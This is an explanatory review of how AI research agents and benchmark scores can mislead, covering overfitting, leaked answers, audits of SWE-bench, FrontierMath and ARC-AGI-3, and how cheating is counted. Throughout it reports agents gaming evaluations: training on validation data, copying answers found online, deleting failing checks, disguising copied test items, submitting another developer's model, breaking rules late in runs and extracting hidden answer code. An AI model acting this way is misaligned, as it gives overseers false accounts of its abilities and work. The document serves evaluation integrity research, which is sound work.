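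The agents first received ordinary numerical scores and ran for up to several hundred rounds. Their validation and holdout results stayed close throughout on all eight data sets. The team repeated the experiment with the one-bit version of the Ladder, which tells the agent only whether a model beat the previous best. Holdout performance was as good as with full scores or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, the gap between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points. The largest gap is more than chance would usually produce on sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples, so a little overfitting may have occurred on at least one task.

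The other restriction limited what the agent passed on. Whenever an agent reached a new best score under numerical feedback, a second agent read the record of its work and summarised the winning method in at most 32 tokens, perhaps two dozen words. A third agent then had to rebuild the model from the summary and the training data, without any validation data or earlier code. By Arora and Zhang's description-length argument, a summary this short can carry a good training method but not an advantage gained by fitting thousands of validation examples.

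In a 64-token version of the experiment, one summary for the sentiment task just named a small pretrained language model, a learning rate and a few other settings. The summary for the language-modelling task used a dense private shorthand to describe a design with about 30 unusual choices. Performance on that task held up when the team cut the summary to 16 tokens but fell sharply at 8.

The third agent came within 5% of the original validation result in 38 of 41 cases. Summaries of 64 tokens gave the same count. All three failures were on the image-classification tasks, where the summary probably left out necessary details.

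The 38 successes are less impressive than they sound because the 5% criterion is relative to the original score. On the sentiment task, the one-bit runs finished at 94.3% accuracy, so any reproduction above 89.8% counted as a success. In a control experiment, agents with an empty summary reached 91.1%, so an agent that knew nothing about the winning method could have passed. The same is true of the census task. On the gene-expression data, however, agents with an empty summary reached about 62%, while the one-bit runs ended at about 75%, so a successful reproduction required information about the method.

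### Reproduction as a test for overfitting

If real gains can be reproduced from a short summary and overfitted ones can't, an evaluator can use reproduction to detect overfitting. To test this, Bertran and colleagues needed agents that overfitted, so they put the validation examples and labels in the agents' workspace and told the agents that their sole objective was to maximise the validation score. For some tasks they also added wrong labels or shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images.

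The agents soon began training on the validation data. Some fine-tuned their models on it, some mixed it into the training set, and some switched to it entirely in a second phase of training. The team checked 102 points at which an agent had reached a new best score. At 38 of them, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

They then had other agents rebuild each model from a summary of up to 128 tokens, and raised an alarm if the rebuilt model fell more than 5% short of the original validation result. The test caught all 38 overfitted models and raised six false alarms among the other 64. A false alarm can arise when the summary omits an important detail, much as three honest results failed to reproduce in the main experiment.

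The perfect detection rate applies to gross overfitting. If the complaint classifier scored 90% on validation data, it would count as overfitted only if its holdout accuracy was below 81.8%, and would trigger an alarm only if the rebuilt version scored below 85.7%. A classifier with 90% on validation data and a true accuracy of 86% would pass, even though a 4-point error could reverse many comparisons between research methods.

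The exploits in this test were also easy to catch. They all required direct use of the validation examples during training, and the rebuilding agents had none of those examples, so they could not have repeated an exploit even with a full description of it. Adaptive overfitting through scores alone is harder to catch because it can produce an ordinary-looking setting. For instance, an agent might try 1,000 random seeds and report the one with the highest score. With 5,000 validation examples, a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, this would inflate the score by about 1.8 points. A seed takes only a few characters to write down, and another agent could use it to reproduce the inflated score exactly.

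Reproduction would also miss memorised answers, because the original and rebuilding agents used the same language model, and any labels it had memorised from its training data would be available to both.

A failed reproduction therefore gives an evaluator good reason to inspect the run, while a successful one rules out only large errors. The method is attractive because it needs no new data, but it requires a full training run for every result checked.

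### Who holds the data

The results of these experiments conflict less than the terms "overfitting" and "noise" suggest. Agents did badly when they could compute their own scores or open the validation data, but did well when the evaluator used a fixed dataset they couldn't access and returned only a score or a single bit. With that kind of evaluator, searches of up to several hundred rounds produced at most small gaps between validation and holdout results.

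It is unclear why the performance of Toledo and colleagues' agents declined. Bertran and colleagues show that agents with access to validation labels will train on them, but only under instructions that pushed them to. Toledo and colleagues' agents may have done some of this unprompted, or they may just have been misled by lucky scores and faulty code. An experiment with four conditions could separate these causes by combining a fixed or changing split with visible or hidden labels, with the evaluator computing all the scores. A decline only with visible labels would favor overfitting as the explanation, while a decline only with changing splits would favor noise.

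The practical advice is the same under either explanation, since an evaluator can fix the split and hide the labels together. Using separate data for the final selection seems less urgent, because it barely changed AIRA2's results. It is still worth doing in long runs, where a widening gap between scores on the two sets would be an early sign of overfitting.

None of these experiments covers a search much longer than several hundred rounds. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent with one GPU can evaluate about 1 to 20 candidates a day on demanding tasks. At that rate, eight workers would evaluate about 24 to 480 in three days. They warn that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents receive more computing power. A task that needs little compute per trial and allows 50,000 trials would be a very different test, particularly if many agents share their results.

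These studies also leave a gap in the evidence on small validation sets. The possible error from reusing a validation set grows as the set shrinks, but the classification tasks in Bertran and colleagues' main experiment had at least 5,000 validation examples. They used sets of 200 and 500 images only in the stress test, where the agents could open the files. If an agent searched honestly for hundreds of rounds against 500 hidden examples, the error from reuse could be larger than any found in these studies.

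The protocol would also not detect memorisation, because a memorised winning solution would raise the search, selection and test scores together. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that a longer search may give the model more chances to recall a winning solution, so some of AIRA2's steady improvement could come from memory.

### Withholding a whole benchmark

In all these experiments, the withheld examples were of roughly the same kind as the ones that guided the search. Researchers often want improvements that hold more broadly. For example, if an agent finds a way to make a language model less deceptive, they want the model to deceive less in general, and a score on new items from the same benchmark can't establish this.

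Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, withheld entire benchmarks from their agents. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. The agents proposed between 44 and 221 training methods per behaviour, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

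The agents received scores on three to five benchmarks for the behaviour they were working on. They knew the names of these benchmarks but did not see the test examples. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

The evaluator combined the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score 0, although its ordinary average would be 53%. This gives agents a reason to avoid methods that work on only one benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

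One further benchmark per behaviour stayed hidden, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing its data. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method with the highest search score did better than the untrained model. This is good evidence that the agents had changed the behaviour and not only the scores they could see. It doesn't show how much of the gain carried over, since a method could lose most of its advantage on the hidden benchmark and still beat the untrained model.

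The next checks used Petri, a tool in which an AI system holds simulated conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, and models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the originals. For these checks, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method that scored best on the hidden benchmark. As they point out, this made the benchmark validation data for the later checks. Petri remained a true test because it had no part in the selection. The chosen methods reduced bad behaviour on Petri in almost every comparison, and their gains on the hidden benchmarks also held on the larger models. Petri results tended to improve as the search scores rose. One would expect the opposite if the later stages of the search had mainly fitted the benchmarks.

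Anthropic, where the study took place, says in its summary that the methods worked on all of these counts. In a less prominent result, however, the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several. The agents never saw the test examples in that case either, so hiding them is not enough to ensure a general result. A model can learn to recognise a benchmark's typical format and do well on new items in that format without behaving differently elsewhere.

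The hidden benchmarks were withheld from the run, but several are public and the agents could search the web, so the language model may still have had information about them. The researchers banned any use of benchmark data and had another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code of every method before training. In one sycophancy run without internet access, results were no worse, which suggests that web search wasn't important there.

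Scores varied randomly here too, and some agents tried to exploit this. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One of these resubmissions reached the top three methods for its behaviour. If scores vary with a standard error of 3 points, the best of ten identical submissions will score about 4.6 points too high on average. Recording only one score for each set of model weights would prevent this, but it would not remove the milder bias from choosing the best of about 150 different methods, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison with human researchers' ideas.

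The study's most ambitious experiment had weaker protection against that bias. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts, the best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent had also used Petri to guide its search, so the 65% is the highest of many noisy scores on the test it was optimising.

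## Run records of agents that obtained answers during an evaluation

Evaluators can hide their own copy of the test labels, but other copies may be available elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues read their agent's code and found that it had downloaded the answers to a public task. Its score had looked like any other strong result.

Suppose an evaluator asks two agents which of three training methods works best on a data set. One agent trains a model with each method and compares the results. The other finds the paper behind the task and copies its conclusion. Both get the same score, and only their run records show the difference. Records also show failed attempts to obtain an answer, which the score does not reflect.

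A run record usually can't show whether the agent needed the answer it found, since the agent might have solved the problem anyway. To find out, the evaluator has to repeat the task with access to the page containing the answer blocked.

### Test answers on the open web

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran this kind of check on three Perplexity search agents: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They use the term "search-time contamination" when a search returns material derived from the test itself, typically a question with its answer. The agents took three benchmarks that don't test web search: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, with 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, with 448 graduate-level science questions, which each agent answered four times.

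Han and colleagues counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data sets and models. This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, about 1% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA attempts, depending on the agent. The official copies of HLE and GPQA are behind an access gate, but other users had uploaded open copies. In one log, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer, found the official answer in such a copy and submitted it instead.

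On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the total HLE score because it affected so few questions, and a difference that small matters only when two systems are nearly tied.

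The full effect may be larger, since the detection program only checked page addresses for "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. It would miss answers on blogs or in papers. In another test, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, so later pages had helped. Some of these pages probably repeated test questions, but others may have been ordinary sources, and the date filter was incomplete. GPQA scores barely changed even without search.

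Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, used a language model to judge whether each retrieved page gave away the answer. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches and reasoning are fully visible, on six medical benchmarks. On one of these benchmarks, the judge model found 83.3% of the leaks that human labelers had identified and raised no false alarms.

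| Benchmark | Questions on which the agent retrieved the answer | Accuracy without web search | Accuracy with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 8% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 3% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE (149 medical questions) | 2% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 1% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

A leaked answer can turn at most one wrong response into a right one, so copying can't raise the score by more than the share of questions that leaked. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, copying could account for the whole 15-point gain from search. Search added 9 points on HLE and 12 on MedXpertQA, but the judge found that the agent had obtained the answers to only 2% and 1% of the questions, so copying can't account for the whole gain on either benchmark unless the judge missed most of the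 leaks.

Wang and colleagues put the inflation on HLE at up to 4%. That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on those where the search results contained no benchmark-related link. These are different sets of questions, though, and a link to a benchmark site often doesn't give an answer. On two of the six benchmarks, the agent did worse on questions where such links appeared. The three HLE answers it retrieved could have added at most 2 points to its score.

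A high leakage rate can go with only a slightly inflated score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and the answer on 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Leaked answers had little room to raise that score, and they should matter more in research tasks that a model usually fails.

### What CAISI found in its own logs

Hamin and Edelman's post defining evaluation cheating also reports a search for it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed logs of evaluations it had run for other purposes, using a method explained in its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Several language models read each log, along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, and rated their confidence that it showed cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an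 average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed the cases where the cheating succeeded.

According to CAISI's *Background*, a solution can count as cheating even if the model broke no stated rule, and CAISI did not try to judge whether the model understood that the solution was unwanted.

On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking contests, GPT-5 solved a challenge three times by finding a solution online, and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software, o3 solved two of 498 tasks after reading a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. Those two tasks account for 0.4 percentage points of its score.

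Grader gaming had somewhat larger effects. The model o4-mini passed five SWE-bench tasks without a proper fix, for example by removing a check that the bug had triggered. Together, these passes added one percentage point to its score. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, five models produced the required effect on a target server without using the vulnerability they were supposed to exploit. This version has only 15 tasks, so one undeserved pass can raise a score by almost 7 percentage points.

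Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess the secret string that solves a Cybench challenge, and none succeeded.

Some answers were in the test environment itself. Agents found the solution to one Cybench task in a configuration file that contained it by accident. In SWE-bench Verified, agents could search the version history of the code repositories and see changes made after the bug report, potentially including the fix. Other users of the benchmark discovered that agents were doing this. CAISI found that Opus 4 had read later changes in some runs but never the official fix for its task, so the effect on its scores was probably small. Other agents may have gained more, since Angulo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which restricting access to later changes lowered measured performance.

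### Agents that contaminate the model they are building

An agent that does research on language models can also contaminate another system. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one of four small base models and ten hours on one GPU to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks. The agents could use the web and choose any training data, but the rules forbade them to train on test data or submit a different model.

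If an agent breaks the first of these rules, the answers it acquired during the run directly contaminate the model it trains. Later tests of that model on the same benchmark will give inflated scores, even with no web access and a perfect log.

Rank and colleagues had another agent, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, inspect the code from each run. In the extended evaluation, this judge raised 23 contamination flags against five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, received 12 of them in 84 runs, or 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro received none.

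Eight of Opus 4.6's flags were on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. Opus 4.6 had only 12 runs on that benchmark, so if each flag is for a separate run, two-thirds of those runs were contaminated, compared with 14% overall.

MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times in its training data, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Other agents wrote test questions into their scripts as "synthetic" examples. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied problems and changed only the function names, by adding a suffix, which Rank and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide the copying.

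In other cases the agent may not have noticed that it was using test material. The data set for BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, has a part labelled "train" that contains the test items, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to recognise this. Opus 4.6 used a public training set that included problems derived from HumanEval. These mistakes inflate a score just as deliberate copying does.

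The judge found one submission of a ready-made model. After repeatedly failing to train its own, Kimi K2.5 submitted the finished version published by the base model's developer and openly stated the reason in its script. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, Claude had also downloaded a finished model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) observes that several of the benchmark's rules look like patches added after such experiments. The published frequencies therefore describe agents that had been explicitly told not to do these things.

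The frequencies also depend on the judge. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may err in both directions but don't measure how often. The judge's instructions allow agents to evaluate on the benchmark during the run. According to *BAITBENCH*, the evaluation script scores models on the test set, so an agent can try several versions and keep the one with the best test score. The unflagged results may therefore still contain some adaptive overfitting.

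*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), in which agents also build models, reports far fewer cases. Its judge found 59 of 60 runs clean. In the remaining run, the agent knowingly downloaded a detector trained partly on the data set used for the test. The detector scored 0.857 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a clean run by a stronger agent reached 0.925. An evaluator who inspected only suspiciously high scores would have missed the contaminated run.

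### Why a new or private test doesn't close this route

A test written after a model's knowledge cutoff can't be in its training data, but an agent may be able to find it online as soon as someone publishes it. Wang and colleagues detected leaks even on HLE and MedXpertQA, which are fairly recent benchmarks.

Keeping the questions private helps, but an agent may still find the documents behind them. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved none of the answers to 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles. A private benchmark built from published articles would presumably have the same weakness. An agent can also read an answer left in a configuration file, whether or not the benchmark is public.

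Leakage also differs between agents on the same benchmark. Gemini Deep Research retrieved answers to 60 of the 100 MedQA questions, and Step Deep Research to nine. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that these agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's data previews. An update to those tools could change that even if the model and the benchmark stayed the same, so evaluators have to check each run.

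Evaluators also differ in the permissions they give agents. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from the other evaluators' published logs.

### Remedies and their costs

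Blocking known copies of a benchmark takes little effort and leaves most of the web available, but the list of blocked sites is never complete. In the contaminated run in *Agent in a Bottle*, the agent got the detector from a mirror site even though Hugging Face was already blocked. The researchers extended the list and repeated the run. Blocking all of Hugging Face also hinders automated research, because the site hosts many of the data sets and models that an agent might legitimately need.

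Removing network access altogether is more reliable. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline, and in its cybersecurity evaluations it allows only software installation and a list of approved sites. Agents had mostly used the internet to install software, so coding evaluations lose little if the evaluator installs the necessary packages in advance. Agents had also used it to read documentation, as a human programmer would.

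Cutting off web access loses more when the task is research, because reading the literature is part of the work. An offline agent may spend its time rediscovering a known method, and its score doesn't measure whether it would have found the relevant paper. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, web search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE, while blocking Hugging Face reduced the scores only modestly, so cutting off the web would have removed far more than the known leaks. Isolation can also fail, as it did during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026.

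Wang and colleagues recommend, as a compromise, that all agents search the same closed collection of sources. Agents can still search the literature, and comparisons are fairer, but someone has to build the collection and remove the answers. For a research task, it can be hard to decide what counts as an answer. If the task is to improve a training method, the paper that introduced the improvement is clearly a leak, but an earlier paper with half of the idea is normal background reading. Excluding everything published after the solution is a workable rule, though it also removes later work that a real researcher would use.

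Evaluators can also tell agents not to look for answers, which takes almost no effort. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges. The rate of cheating was 33.0% without a rule, 18.6% with a standard warning and 8.5% with a severe one, and the warnings did not reduce the share of challenges that models solved honestly. But eight models passed some challenges by cheating even under the severe warning, and the cheating shifted from web search towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure.

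Instructions may also lose their effect over a long run. In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote after about two and a half hours that the rules did not allow it to generate training data with OpenAI's service. After about seven hours and several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the model's context.

Reviewing transcripts allows agents to work under realistic conditions, but the main difficulty is reading them. CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare behaviour and that reading everything by hand takes too long, so it uses language models to select cases for people to check. The models became more reliable once they had the intended solutions. However, a file of solutions in a convenient format could also leak, so CAISI suggests that benchmark makers might share it only on request.

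Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* announces that a judge will examine every passing trial and that submitters can challenge the judge's findings. The maintainers say the most common loophole is finding solutions on the internet. Checking only passing trials saves work and misses little inflation, because a failed trial doesn't raise the pass rate. On research tasks with a continuous score, the evaluator would have to review every result that counts towards the average.

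For most research evaluations, the best option is probably to keep literature search available, block known copies of the test and review the logs. If a log shows that the agent found an answer, the evaluator can repeat the task with that source blocked, as Han and colleagues did. This requires a second run but shows how the agent performs without the leaked answer.

### The known rate and the true rate

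An agent that retrieves a leaked answer can be identified only if the evaluation keeps a log of its searches. Angulo and colleagues point out that most documented cases involve highly capable agents, but that evaluations of these agents are also the ones that produce detailed records. The documented cases therefore can't show how much more common the problem is among such agents.

Published logs let outsiders correct later for answers that agents obtained during a run. The SWE-bench project hosts logs for its leaderboard entries, so users could assess the effect of the repository-history loophole after it was discovered. Commercial research agents often return only a summary and a list of web addresses. With such agents, Wang and colleagues had to match the visited pages to the questions and confirm the leaks by hand, and they could not see what the agents had searched for.

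Even with logs, the measured rate of cheating depends on the conditions and on how reviewers count. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes on Cybench when agents had no rule against it, while earlier audits of the same benchmark had found it in 0.3% to 3.4% of logs. These percentages have different denominators. If agents make 1,000 attempts, pass 100 and cheat in 37 of the passes, the rate is 37% of passes but 3.7% of logs. The studies also differed in their models, instructions and methods of review, so their results don't show how fast cheating has grown.

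Published rates can also be higher than the rate in a typical evaluation. Wang and colleagues chose medical benchmarks partly because so many exam-preparation sites and forums copy their questions, and a new research task is unlikely to have leaked as widely. Other rates may be too low, because Han and colleagues counted only one website and CAISI acknowledges that its reviewers may have missed cases. None of these rates is a reliable estimate for an evaluation whose logs nobody has read.

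## Audits and revisions of the benchmarks

An agent can do its task honestly and still get a misleading score, because the test may be faulty or its maintainers may have changed it since the last measurement. Coding, mathematics and puzzle benchmarks were audited or revised in 2026, and the published details give some idea of how much the same model's score can change.

### Correct fixes that fail the test

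SWE-bench Verified is a bug-fixing benchmark of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024. Models can't see the tests that grade their fixes. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible for the slow progress.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require a detail that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report, so a fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests also check features that the bug report doesn't mention.

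OpenAI found faults in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 problems it audited, which were those that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because a faulty test is a common reason for failing. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share is probably higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Any faults there are more likely to be lenient tests, since a test that accepts a wrong fix doesn't make models fail.

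If all 82 problems were impossible, a model with no prior exposure to them could score at most 83.6%, so the leading score of 80.9% was close to the limit. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the bug report did not explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning included the software version in which that parameter first appeared. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, which shows that they had been exposed to the benchmark, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected.

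Exposure to the fixes is especially useful on faulty problems, because skill at fixing bugs doesn't help a model guess an arbitrary function name. Once models can solve most of the sound problems, further gains depend increasingly on what they remember. A one-point gain therefore came to mean something different, although nobody had edited the benchmark. The 31 problems are 6.2% of the total, about as much as the whole six-month rise. This doesn't show that exposure caused the rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

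### The same problem in the replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but retracted that advice in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to each task, and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

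That figure is a share of the whole benchmark, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16.4%, not 59.4%. The comparison is rough because the two audits used different methods.

The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), but only 531 were sound by the lower count of broken tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these have weak tests that an incomplete fix can pass. On others, the model may have guessed a detail that an overly strict test required, or it may have already known the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

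The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and broken tasks can't explain most of that rise. Even if the earlier model passed only sound tasks and the later one passed every broken task, the pass rate on sound tasks would have risen from 32% to 73% by the lower count of broken tasks, or from 35% to 70% by the engineers' count. Performance on sound tasks therefore rose by at least 35 points, though some of that could still come from exposure or copying.

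### Corrected answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, many at research level, whose answers a program can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of 50 problems and removed seven.

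As an extreme case, suppose that all 19 of those Tier 4 problems had wrong official answers. A mathematician who solved all 50 problems correctly would have scored 62% on the old version and 100% on the new one. A graph joining the two scores would show a 38-point gain with no change in ability. The real effect was presumably smaller, because some errors may not have affected the grading. Scores rose across the board but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces posts by Epoch AI.

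OpenAI cited a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 when it launched GPT-6 Astra. A score that high would have been suspicious on the old version, because a model could match its wrong answers only by making the same mistakes or having seen the answers. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some problems, so the remaining problems provide better evidence about OpenAI's models.

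### One model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports two scores for the model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. From one move to the next, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write down. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. Each of the two is the best result from six settings of reasoning effort:

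| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affects both the headline score and the apparent effect of reasoning effort. Reasoning effort appears to matter a great deal under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the Provider Adapter, because every score there is near the maximum.

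OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness before Astra's release. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI points out that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable for customers who would use the model with the changed settings. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing companies because it tests every model under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labeled.

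However, people can overlook which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, and TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness, an apparent gain of 92.1 points. On the Standard harness alone, the gain is 54.9 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The other 37.2 points come from switching Astra to the Provider Adapter.

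### Three ways to count cheating

A score can also depend on how evaluators treat attempts that broke the rules. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time.

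In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested on its usual harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
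| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. They differ so much partly because the suite has few long tasks, which largely determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of these tasks. How METR treats cheating attempts also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

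Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but it understates the model's skill if the model could have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as success measures the ability to satisfy the grader by any means. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating makes the estimate too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining attempts are the easier ones.

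METR's usual rule seems the best of the three for a trend line, but even under a fixed rule, measured horizons will grow more slowly than skill if newer models cheat more often.

### Replacing a language-model judge

Program tests can't grade a research report, so many research-agent benchmarks use a language model as the judge. The maintainers may replace the judge with a better one, or its provider may update it. No maintainer of such a benchmark seems to have published scores from an old and a new judge on the same submissions, so how much a change of judge typically affects scores is unknown. The audit of SWE-bench Pro gives a hint from a related task. Two careful review processes examined the same 286 coding tasks, and their counts of broken tasks differed by 49.

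A simple calculation shows what could happen. If a share q of an agent's reports is good, and the judge passes a share a of the good reports and a share b of the bad ones, the measured pass rate is

q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose the old judge passes 90% of good reports and 20% of bad ones, while the new judge passes 95% and 5%. An agent whose reports are good 40% of the time scores 48% with the old judge and 41% with the new one. For an agent whose reports are good 80% of the time, the scores are 76% and 77%. The new judge makes fewer errors of both kinds, but it lowers the first agent's score by 7 points and raises the second's by 1, so no fixed correction can convert old scores into new ones.

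If the maintainers have stored old reports, they can grade them with a new judge and compare the two judges without rerunning any agents, even if the old agents are no longer available. METR could calculate three horizons because it had the records of every run. A change in the harness or the wording of a task is more expensive to check because the agents have to repeat the work.

### Bridging between versions

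The general remedy is bridging, which means running old and new systems on both versions of a benchmark. Suppose an old research agent scored 50% on version 1 and a new agent scored 68% on version 2. The 18-point difference mixes the agent's improvement with the effect of the new version. Two more runs separate them:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 50% | 60% |
| New agent | 57% | 68% |

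The new agent scores 7 points higher than the old one on version 1 and 8 points higher on version 2. Changing the version added 10 points to the old agent's score and 11 to the new agent's, so less than half of the apparent 18-point gain reflects improvement in the agent. Here, both versions give nearly the same estimate of that improvement. If the version effect differs greatly between the agents, there is no single answer, and the maintainers should report the gain on each version.

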